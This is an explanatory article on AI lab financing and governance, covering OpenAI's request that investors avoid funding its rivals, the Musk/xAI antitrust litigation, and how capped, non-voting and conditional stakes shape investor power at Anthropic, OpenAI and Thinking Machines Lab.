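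Brockman replied that he was about to meet Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and planned to offer him the chance to buy shares in an upcoming sale if he agreed not to invest in competitors building large models. The messages Heath published do not show whether Brockman made the offer or how Collison responded.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so Altman believed it had this leverage before it had a famous product. His message also makes the 2024 request look less like a routine precaution, because he described such promises as a privilege of very few companies. But a real conflict of interest prompted the message. Hoffman had access to the board's confidential discussions while helping to start a competitor, which would give a company reason to worry about its secrets as well as its investors' loyalty.

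### What Altman said under oath

Musk helped found OpenAI and donated more than $44 million to it. He sued the company in 2024, and xAI later joined the case. In November they asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. Among other things, it would have stopped OpenAI from making or enforcing agreements not to invest in its competitors.

At a hearing on the motion, xAI pressed for an answer from Altman himself, and OpenAI then submitted his sworn declaration. Foretek (2025) reported on the declaration on 6 February 2025 in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes the declaration's main passage.

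Altman denied that he or, to his knowledge, anyone else at OpenAI had told any investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest in OpenAI only if they did not invest in its competitors. According to Altman, OpenAI had told certain investors who would receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that it would end their rights to that information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said this restriction was necessary to prevent misuse of the information and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

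| Account | Who gave it | What OpenAI wanted | Cost of backing a rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slashdot, quoting the Financial Times | Three unnamed people | An exclusive funding arrangement | None mentioned |
| Hu and colleagues | Unnamed sources | No funding for five named companies | None mentioned; request not binding |
| The Information | Two unnamed people | No funding for four named companies | No punishment, according to one of them |
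| Altman's declaration | Altman, under oath | No non-passive stakes in competitors for certain investors | Loss of confidential information |

Altman denied that OpenAI had set the condition Musk alleged, but he described a penalty that The Information's source had said did not exist. Perhaps OpenAI asked all its investors to avoid the listed companies but set a penalty only for those with information rights. Or the source may have meant only that investors would not lose their shares.

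The declaration deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because Altman could face prosecution for lying under oath. But he was defending his company, and in the passage the court quoted, he did not deny that OpenAI had a list or that it had asked investors to avoid the companies on it. Someone at OpenAI could have told investors that it would prefer they didn't fund the five companies, and investors could have taken this as a serious warning while still being free to invest. That would fit both the Financial Times report and Altman's declaration.

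### How losing information works as a penalty

Suppose a fund owns $500 million of OpenAI shares and has the right to see OpenAI's confidential accounts and plans. The fund wants to lead a $300 million investment in a rival and take a seat on the rival's board. Under the arrangement Altman described, it can make the investment and keep its OpenAI shares, but OpenAI will stop sending it that information.

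Losing access to the accounts matters most when the fund has to decide whether to buy more shares. Suppose OpenAI offers it another $400 million of shares a year later. The fund thinks it is equally likely to gain 50% ($200 million) or lose 30% ($120 million), and it could tell from the accounts which will happen. With the accounts, it would buy only in the good case, for an expected profit of $100 million (half of $200 million). Without them, it would still buy, but its expected profit would be $40 million (half of $200 million minus half of $120 million). The accounts are therefore worth $60 million to the fund.

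In general, if q is the chance of the good outcome, G the gain and L the loss, perfect information is worth the smaller of

q × G and (1 − q) × L

Real accounts are less revealing, so they would be worth less than this. The fund will lead the rival's round only if it expects to earn more than it would from its next-best investment, by at least the value of the information it gives up. The fund also has other uses for the accounts, such as reporting the value of its stake to its own investors.

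An investor loses nothing if it never had information rights or if it buys only a small passive stake in the rival. The quoted passage does not define "non-passive", but investors generally call a stake passive if it comes without a board seat or any other role in running the company. A large asset manager that owns a little of every lab would therefore probably avoid the penalty, which would fall mainly on venture firms that receive OpenAI's confidential plans, expect to buy more of its shares, and want to be closely involved with a competitor.

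Those firms may also be the ones a young competitor most wants as lead investors, for their help and reputation. The penalty could deprive a rival of this help even if the rival still raised all the money it needed. By 2024, Anthropic and xAI could probably manage without another adviser, but a smaller company might find a good lead investor hard to replace.

### The case for ordinary protection of secrets

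OpenAI had a sensible reason for a rule like this. Its investors might see its revenue, spending plans and forthcoming products, and a fund manager who also sat on Anthropic's board would find it hard to ignore that information in Anthropic's meetings. Even an honest manager might steer Anthropic away from a product because OpenAI was about to release a better one. OpenAI argued in its court papers that experienced investors are more useful to a company if they can see sensitive information, and that it can share more with them if they are not also deeply involved with a competitor.

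The NVCA template partly supports Altman's claim about industry practice. It leaves open whether a fund that owns part of a competitor loses its information rights. Under OpenAI's rule, as Altman described it, a fund loses them if its stake is non-passive. The rule seems to be a recognisable version of a common clause, but the template does not show how many companies extend the exclusion this far.

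OpenAI's board had also tried to set a similar rule for its own directors. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that by April 2023 the board had agreed that a director's conflict of interest was too serious if they were closely involved with a company that trained its own competing frontier models. Altman then proposed that another director, Adam D'Angelo, step down because of his company's chatbot, Poe, which used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that D'Angelo's company did not train such models. Her testimony, excerpted in Heath's column, is one side's recollection of a bitter dispute, but it suggests that people at OpenAI disagreed about how broad a reasonable conflict rule should be.

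The same problem arises with the 2024 list. Perplexity and Glean were mainly application companies, so secrets about training the most capable models would have been of limited use, although OpenAI's product plans and prices could have helped them a great deal. More importantly, OpenAI could have protected its secrets by cutting off a conflicted investor's access to information, as Altman said it would, without asking investors to stay out of a rival altogether. The secrecy defence is strong if Altman's declaration describes everything OpenAI asked for. But if the Financial Times was right that OpenAI expected exclusive funding, secrecy explains only part of the request, and the rest looks like an attempt to make it harder for competitors to raise money.

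### Why Musk and xAI called it a boycott

Musk and xAI argued that OpenAI and Microsoft violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, by issuing a "fund no competitors" edict. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone does not violate it, so the plaintiffs needed to show an agreement and explain why it was unreasonable.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without examining their effects on the market. One is a group boycott, in which competitors combine to cut another company off from suppliers or customers it needs. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which means they examine the market in detail and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits.

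Which legal rule applies depends on who agreed with whom. If OpenAI separately asks ten funds to avoid xAI and each accepts for its own reasons, there are ten vertical agreements, between a company and its suppliers of money, which courts would usually judge under the rule of reason. If the ten funds also agree with one another to avoid xAI, they have made a horizontal agreement, between competitors, and the per se rule can apply. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke boycott, with OpenAI as the hub and the funds as the spokes. The plaintiffs also alleged a classic boycott, agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft.

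The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission set out their view of the law in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (January 2025). They took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true, but several of their points would have helped him. They argued that the funds would not need a formal agreement, because a court can infer a tacit one if a company invites others to join a boycott and they act as though they have accepted. They said the organiser does not have to compete with the other members, and cited Apple, which broke the law by organising a price-fixing agreement among book publishers although it was not a publisher. They also argued that a boycott is not excused because the victim could find supplies elsewhere.

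Under this approach, xAI would have had a stronger case if each fund had known that the others had received the same request and they had all stopped investing in xAI. But in an oversubscribed round, each fund would have its own reason to comply, so ten funds could make the same choice without any agreement. A court would probably want more evidence than their similar behaviour.

### What the court decided

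On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue the injunction. She held that Musk had no standing to bring this claim because he had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed him personally. That left xAI's claim, which relied on articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. She gave the articles little weight because they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. xAI had no declaration from any investor confirming its theory and no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott. The judge would not infer an agreement from their close business relationship.

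xAI did submit some declarations with its reply, but the judge disregarded them because they came too late for OpenAI to answer. One witness swore that it was common knowledge among investors that OpenAI made an allocation conditional on not funding competitors. This directly contradicts Altman's declaration, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered such evidence too weak to change the result even if it had arrived in time. A statement that "everyone knew" a condition existed is much less useful than a contract, an email or testimony from an investor who received the demand.

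xAI also had not answered OpenAI's argument that its preference for exclusive investors might have legitimate benefits. Finally, the judge found no irreparable harm, which a plaintiff must show to get an injunction before trial. xAI had not denied that it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. The agencies' argument about alternative supplies did not help xAI here, because it concerned whether a boycott is illegal, not whether xAI would suffer lasting damage before trial.

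The judge decided only that xAI's evidence fell well short of what an injunction requires. She did not decide whether OpenAI imposed the condition or whether doing so would have been lawful. She wrote that she took "no position on the ultimate issue of fact" and called the outcome debatable.

A month later she set a trial date for the dispute over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). Only two of Musk's 26 claims went to trial in the spring of 2026, both about OpenAI abandoning its original non-profit structure. The exclusivity request was not one of them (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had brought the two claims too late, so it did not decide whether he was right about them (Fortune, 2026).

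The antitrust claims were still pending. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, described a possible second phase of the trial on them, but thought that testimony in the first phase had made them harder to prove. The judge remarked that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry. In July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Musk then won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, as Swift and Wilts (2026) reported on 10 July in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They doubted that his claims would succeed.

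### Did investors stay away from the rivals?

Several large investors already owned shares in both OpenAI and a company on its list before the request. Sequoia Capital had bought OpenAI shares from existing holders at a $20 billion valuation, then joined xAI's $6 billion round in the spring of 2024, The Information reported. It compared this way of investing to buying an index fund. The table lists overlaps that became public, and there were probably others.

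| Investor | OpenAI stake | Rival on the list | Timing of the overlap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequoia Capital | Bought at a $20 billion valuation | xAI | By May 2024 | The Information |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Size not reported | xAI | By October 2024 | Slashdot, quoting the Financial Times |
| Fidelity | Size not reported | xAI | By October 2024 | Hu and colleagues |
| Some OpenAI investors, not named | Size not reported | xAI | By March 2025 | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
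| Amazon | $50 billion promised | Anthropic | From early 2026 | Bloomberg |

The first three overlaps show that spreading money across rival labs was already an established strategy, which makes sense for a fund that doesn't know which lab will win. All three came before OpenAI's request, and Reuters reported that existing investments were exempt, so they are not evidence that anyone defied OpenAI.

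The investor overlap described in the court's order is more informative but harder to date. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and had raised more than $11 billion by March 2025, so much of the additional money may have come after OpenAI made its request. The order does not specify which OpenAI investors contributed or when. It does establish that the request had not completely cut xAI off from OpenAI's investors, since xAI could easily have denied OpenAI's statement and did not.

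None of this shows how many investments OpenAI prevented. If 30 funds own OpenAI shares, 12 of them would like to back xAI, and the request deters four, outsiders see eight funds with stakes in both companies. They would see the same thing if only eight had been interested in the first place. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing which funds had considered xAI and turned it down, or comparing OpenAI's investors with similar funds that owned no OpenAI shares, before and after October 2024. Even that comparison might not settle the question, because there are few funds and they have many other reasons to choose one lab over another.

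The one reported example of a lost investment comes from one of the late declarations, in which xAI's chief financial officer swore that a venture investor with OpenAI shares had told him it would not invest in xAI because of OpenAI's request. But he worked for the company that was suing, his account was secondhand, and the investor might have used the request as a polite excuse for declining. The investor who told The Information that OpenAI's objection would not be enough was also anonymous, and had not yet had to act on that claim. Both accounts could be true, since a request with no clear legal force would probably sway some funds and not others.

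The request would be most likely to sway a fund that had a large OpenAI stake and hoped to buy more. Thrive Capital, which had an option to invest another $1 billion, had much more to lose than a fund with a small passive holding.

However, the request could affect only the investors OpenAI wanted, and the reported minimum investment kept their number small. A fund that OpenAI turned away had no reason to honour the request, and might have been keener to back Anthropic once it could not get OpenAI shares.

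Losing a few investors also does little damage to a rival with more offers than it needs, though it might have to accept a slightly lower price. Anthropic filled two very large rounds in 2026, so it could evidently replace any investors OpenAI discouraged. Losing one fund would matter more to a company with only three or four serious offers.

In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to take its largest cheque, $50 billion, from Amazon, which was already one of the largest backers of Anthropic, a rival on OpenAI's list. This did not break the 2024 request as Reuters had described it, because Amazon had first invested in Anthropic before OpenAI made it. OpenAI could not easily have replaced Amazon, so it was in a much weaker position to demand exclusivity than it had been with venture funds in 2024.

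## What do capped and non-voting stakes take away from an investor?

Amazon has accepted limits at Anthropic that an investor of its size would normally resist. Its shares carry no general voting rights, and its contract restricts how large its stake can grow. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap on their profits.

These three limits are easy to confuse, but each takes something different from the investor.

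| Limit | What the investor gives up | What the investor keeps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capped return | Profit above a set amount | All the profit below it | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Ownership cap | The chance to own more than a set percentage | The full profit on its shares | Google and Amazon at Anthropic |
| Non-voting share | A say in general shareholder votes | The same claim on the company's value as a voting share | Anthropic's Class N shares |

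### A limit on profit

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

If an investor puts in an amount I under a cap of m times, and its stake would be worth V without the cap, it receives the smaller of

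V and m × I

An investor that put in $10 million under the 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. If its stake would otherwise pay $400 million, the cap makes no difference. If the stake would otherwise pay $1.5 billion, the investor receives $1 billion and the non-profit gets the other $500 million.

Very few investments return 100 times the money, so a cap at that level cost the first investors nothing in most of the outcomes they could expect. A lower cap on a later investment, made at a higher valuation, could cost an investor much more. An investor who bought in at OpenAI's 2024 valuation of $157 billion would reach a tenfold cap once OpenAI was worth about $1.6 trillion, if OpenAI issued no more shares. Venture funds rely on rare, enormous successes, and a cap reduces the profit from them.

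A capped return does not directly affect an investor's control. OpenAI could have given its capped investors votes, but it left the non-profit's board in charge of the for-profit arm.

The caps ended on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and investors' capped interests became ordinary shares. According to press reports, investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The non-profit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for its stake in the new company.

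### A limit on the size of a stake

An ownership cap limits how large a stake an investor can hold but doesn't limit the profit on that stake. Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 15%, according to Fortune (2026), which cited court documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings, gives the limit as 14.99%.

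When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Google bought another $10 billion of them in a private sale. Under the purchase agreement, if this took Google over its ownership limit, it would receive fewer shares and provide the rest of the money through a rollover note, a debt that it could exchange for shares later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic would still have received the full $10 billion, so an ownership cap doesn't have to limit how much money a lab can raise from an investor.

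Google ended up with 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon with 14.6%, according to the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's stake is under its limit, but Amazon's seems to be over the 12% limit reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), based on contracts Anthropic had filed a month earlier.

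### How Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% limit

Before the listing, Amazon held non-voting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are debts that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the final prospectus that the notes, with a face value of $6.2 billion, convert into about 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.37 a share. Investors in the listing paid $83 a share. The 12% limit restricts how many notes Amazon can convert at one time.

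At the listing, all of Amazon's preferred stock became Class N shares, but only some of its notes did.

| Amazon's holding | Shares (millions) | Share of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From preferred stock | 1,643.7 | 12.4% |
| From notes converted at the listing | 292.8 | 2.2% |
| Total after the listing | 1,936.5 | 14.6% |
| Notes not yet converted | 1,547.7 | |
| Total if every note converted | 3,484.1 | 23.6% |

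The percentages are based on the 13.22 billion shares that existed after the listing and the private sale, except the last, which also counts the new shares Amazon would receive. Measured against existing shares, Amazon's preferred stock alone took it past 12%, so it should not have been able to convert any notes. But it converted notes into 292.8 million shares, so the limit must use a larger total than the number of existing shares.

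Anthropic has also promised shares it has not yet issued, for example to employees with stock options. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.14 billion shares when all of these are included, which makes Amazon's 1.94 billion only 10.7% of the company. If Amazon converted as many notes as it was allowed to, its stake is exactly 12%, which implies a total of about 16.1 billion. The contract therefore probably counts some of the promised shares and leaves out others. The 12% and 14.6% figures are compatible because they are based on the same shares but different totals.

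The limit has cost Amazon little so far. At $83 a share, its unconverted notes were worth about $128 billion. They convert into a fixed number of shares as long as the price stays far above $3.37, so they gain and lose value much as shares would. At the end of each quarter, Amazon can convert more notes if there is room under the limit, and issuing shares to others creates room. Anthropic will repay any notes left at maturity in cash, and Amazon could lose a lot if that payment were much lower than the value of the shares.

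Amazon also had the right to waive the limit for the listing and chose not to.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic had five classes of common stock after its listing. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out their rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
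| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the directors |

The general vote covers the matters that shareholders normally decide, including the election of any directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the final prospectus and lists a bot alongside Zinner in its byline. Anthropic's filing confirms that the Trust elects a majority.

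Anthropic's co-founders needed a special share to keep control because their stakes were small. Chief executive Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, and the other six owned roughly as much each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, citing The Information.

At many technology companies, founders hold shares with ten or more votes each and lose votes as they sell them. Anthropic's Class F share instead has 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares the company issues. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to vote the Class F share. This could matter because each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Class F lapses if, for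 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it. Class T has no expiry date.

Shareholders do not choose the trustees either. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. At the time of the listing, the Trust had four members and one vacancy, and its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

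### How much can a large shareholder decide?

Suppose an investor buys a fifth of all the Class A shares. Its part of the general vote is

20% × 49.9% = 9.98%

A fifth of the Class A shares would have cost an investor roughly $140 billion at the listing price. The investor would get 9.98% of the vote on three board seats and no vote on the other four. The price is based on about 8.5 billion Class A shares, which is the total if Amazon, Google, the other buyers in the private sale and a charitable fund that Anthropic owns hold all the Class N shares.

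The investor also could not win by persuading other investors to join it. If every Class A shareholder voted for one candidate and the co-founders' Class F share went to another, the co-founders' candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The co-founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about a fifth of the class, so they would have about 60% of the general vote if they all voted the same way. In its filing, Anthropic warned Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

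When most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, however, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate who wins 70% of the Class A votes (49.9% of the total) then also receives 70% of the Class F votes (50.1%), and so 70% of the total. The investor with a fifth of Class A would have the equivalent of 20% of the general vote instead of 9.98%, but still for only three seats.

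The Trust's control of the other four seats is also limited. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. According to Rijo, the employees vote through Class E shares, which they lose if they leave to work for a competitor. Only people inside the company can use this check on the Trust, so outside investors could not gain it by buying more shares.

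### The private sale of shares without votes

Seven companies bought Anthropic shares in the private sale alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid about $26.0 billion for 313,253,007 shares, all of them Class N, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026).

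| Buyer | Amount paid | Shares (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | 120.5 |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 120.5 |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | 12.0 |
| Micron | $1 billion | 12.0 |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 12.0 |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 |

The seven paid $83 a share, the same price as public investors whose shares carried a vote. The lack of a discount is only weak evidence of Anthropic's leverage. The vote that came with a Class A share was worth very little, because the co-founders could already outvote everyone else. A Class N share also generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Nvidia can sell its shares on the stock market for the same price as anybody else's.

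Almost half of the $26 billion also came from earlier deals. Google was exercising an option it had obtained in 2026, and AMD's purchase counted towards the up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock it had promised to buy in a July hardware supply agreement. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors suspects that Nvidia was also carrying out an agreement disclosed in 2025, but this is an inference. So Google and AMD, at least, did not accept non-voting shares simply because they were desperate for a late place in the listing.

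Still, Anthropic could have managed without the seven. Its prospectus stated that the public offering would go ahead even if the private sale fell through. Days before the listing, the company planned to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. It ended up selling more shares at a higher price, raising about $93.5 billion in the public offering.

### Who controls the board at OpenAI?

OpenAI's investors do not choose any of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints them all and can replace them at any time. Even Microsoft, whose stake was slightly larger than the foundation's in October 2025, had no right to elect a director.

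On paper, Anthropic's shareholders have more say than OpenAI's because they vote on three board seats, but this makes little practical difference as long as Anthropic's co-founders agree with one another. The more important difference is who holds control. Anthropic's co-founders have large personal stakes in the company, while its trustees have no financial interest in it. A non-profit foundation that owns about a quarter of the business controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was less of an outside check than its legal powers suggest.

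### Founder control at Thinking Machines Lab

The terms at Thinking Machines Lab are less certain because the company has published no comparable filing. According to 2025 press reports based on unnamed sources, Mira Murati's vote on the board equals the number of other directors plus one. If there were four others, she would have five votes to their four and would always win.

Under such terms, an investor with a board seat could still be unable to block any board decision. Its director could read the board's papers and argue with Murati, which is more than Amazon's Class N shares entitle it to at Anthropic. But all the other directors together could not overrule her or, presumably, dismiss her as chief executive.

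The reports also described shares held by the founding team that carry 100 times the normal number of votes, which Murati can cast on the team's behalf. If the reports are accurate, then before her company had released a product, she obtained more personal control over it than any single co-founder has at Anthropic.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Investors evidently accept weak voting rights in many companies that have neither a frontier model nor a safety mission. The labs' terms are more unusual in their details, such as a trust that elects most of the board or a director who can outvote all the others.

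### Did the labs' leverage make investors give up votes?

Leverage explains the position of Anthropic's Class A shareholders fairly well. Before the listing, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve voting control for the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders had little to gain by agreeing except the listing and the founders' goodwill. Public investors then bought more than a billion shares whose votes could hardly ever change an outcome. If they had objected strongly, the price would probably have fallen below the planned range instead of rising above it.

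Competition among investors is a weaker explanation for Class N, because a desperate company can also have investors without votes. In 1997, Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares in Apple, which was then close to failure and could not have used competition among eager investors to impose that term. Microsoft was also Apple's rival and supplier, much as Google is Anthropic's, so the terms of a non-voting stake may depend more on the relationship between the companies than on who needs the money more.

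Class N shares regain their votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Anthropic would have little reason to allow this if it simply wanted fewer outside votes. The conversion rule also takes votes away from particular holders, most of which sell to Anthropic and some of which compete with it. Anthropic might not want Google to vote on its affairs, and Google might be worried about regulators believing it has that power.

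### Avoiding merger review

Regulators can treat the purchase of even a minority stake as a merger if it gives the buyer enough influence. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, which may be much less than control. The deal must also meet one of the size tests. In 2024, the main tests were met if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or if the deal gave the companies a combined share of at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.

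In 2024 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Anthropic's partnerships with its two largest strategic investors, Amazon and Google. In the Amazon decision, in September, the reason was that Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, which meant it could not investigate that partnership either.

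Only the Google decision supports the idea that giving up votes can keep a deal out of merger review. Even there, having no votes is unlikely to be enough on its own, because the CMA also considers board representation, commercial agreements and other sources of influence. But votes would have made it harder for Google to argue that it had no material influence.

Amazon could not count on the same outcome now. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so its UK turnover is almost certainly far above the threshold. If the CMA reviewed the partnership again, the result would probably depend on how much influence Amazon has over Anthropic, and Amazon's lack of voting rights would help its case.

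This may also be why the two companies limit the size of their stakes. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any shareholding of 15% or more to see whether it confers material influence, and Google's limit is 14.99%. The match could be a coincidence, since other laws use similar thresholds. Amazon's 12% limit is stronger evidence. Amazon could have waived it but kept it, even though this left notes worth $128 billion unconverted, so it seems to have had its own reasons for owning less of Anthropic, whatever Anthropic wanted.

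American merger rules create a similar incentive. Companies generally have to notify the authorities before buying a large amount of voting stock, but usually not before buying shares that cannot vote for directors. In July 2024, while regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI, Microsoft also gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it had held for less than a year.

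The stakes still draw criticism even though investors gave up votes. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Lichtenberg reports that in November 2026 she told Axios the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

### Accounting and disclosure

Under US accounting rules, an investor with "significant influence" over a company generally has to include its share of that company's profits or losses in its own results. The rules presume that an investor has this influence if it holds at least 20% of the voting shares. If a lab lost $10 billion in a year, an investor with a 20% voting stake would normally include $2 billion of that loss in its results, even if the stake had risen in value. Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI this way, and OpenAI's losses have reduced Microsoft's reported profits.

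Between January and September 2026, Amazon booked gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments, largely thanks to Anthropic. It revalues its Anthropic convertible notes every quarter and, before the listing, valued its preferred stock at the last price at which similar shares had sold. On 30 September it valued its whole Anthropic position at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

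Amazon's executives would presumably prefer these results to a share of a lab's losses. But no public document shows that Amazon gave up its votes for accounting reasons, and the accounting benefit would shrink if Anthropic became reliably profitable. That benefit was more likely a welcome side effect.

Non-voting investors also appear less prominently in Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the sections on main shareholders and related-party dealings define both groups by voting shares. So Amazon and Google fall outside both definitions, even though each owns more of Anthropic than any of its co-founders. The prospectus does disclose their stakes and contracts elsewhere.

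### Earning money without a vote

Having no vote may not matter much to a strategic investor that makes money from the lab in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power it reserved. Both companies also keep a fee when their cloud customers buy access to Claude. Sales through the marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

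Amazon and Google have also profited from their shares without needing a vote. By Lichtenberg's calculation, they had put about $51 billion into Anthropic, including Google's purchase at the listing, and their shares were worth roughly $260 billion more than that at the listing price. As long as Anthropic's growth raises the value of both its shares and its orders for computing power, Amazon and Google want much the same thing as its management.

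Anthropic's interests could diverge from those of Amazon and Google. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that buy Claude, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Anthropic might also want to move its spending to a cheaper supplier or reduce the fees it pays to the marketplaces. Amazon and Google could not vote to stop it, but Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not.

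## What means of pressure do investors still have?

An investor without a useful vote can still pressure a lab by withholding promised money, limiting its supply of chips, suing it, or making its directors' jobs harder. Any investor can also refuse to buy new shares, as many apparently did when OpenAI struggled to fill a funding round in late 2026.

### Money that depends on a condition

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to pay OpenAI $15 billion at the end of March and set out the terms for another $35 billion in a separate letter. According to heise's *Record Funding*, which cites Bloomberg, the technological milestone that could trigger the second payment is artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI about as capable as a person.

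The letter attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) gave Amazon more freedom than press reports suggested. A listing or the milestone would have obliged Amazon to pay, but Amazon could also buy some or all of the shares earlier, at a fixed price of about $688 each. If the shares had risen to $900, Amazon could have paid $35 billion for stock worth about $46 billion. If they had fallen to $500, Amazon could have waited, and OpenAI would have struggled to find another buyer at $688. Amazon's power to withhold the money would therefore have been greatest when OpenAI was in trouble.

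Amazon's promise would also have lapsed if the two companies had ended a separate agreement to offer services based on OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. A commercial dispute could therefore have cost OpenAI any of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid.

Amazon paid early, before OpenAI had listed its shares, and did not explain its decision. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial site, cites the Financial Times's sources as saying that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. If so, Amazon was waiting for the right to sell OpenAI more cloud services, and gave up its power to withhold the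 money once it had that right.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it money on conditions.

| Investor and lab | Amount promised | What the money depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $35 billion | A listing or a milestone, unless Amazon chose to pay earlier |
| Google, Anthropic | $30 billion | Revenue targets, if Google chose to apply them |
| AMD, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
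| Broadcom, Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in loans | Anthropic can use the loans only to pay rent on equipment from Broadcom |

AMD would have had trouble using its condition as a threat, since meeting it depends partly on AMD delivering the chips. Anthropic's listing also removed some of these conditions. Through Google's and AMD's purchases in the private sale, Anthropic received $12.5 billion of the conditional money early, without having to meet the conditions. Zinner calculates that this left $10 billion of conditional money from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD.

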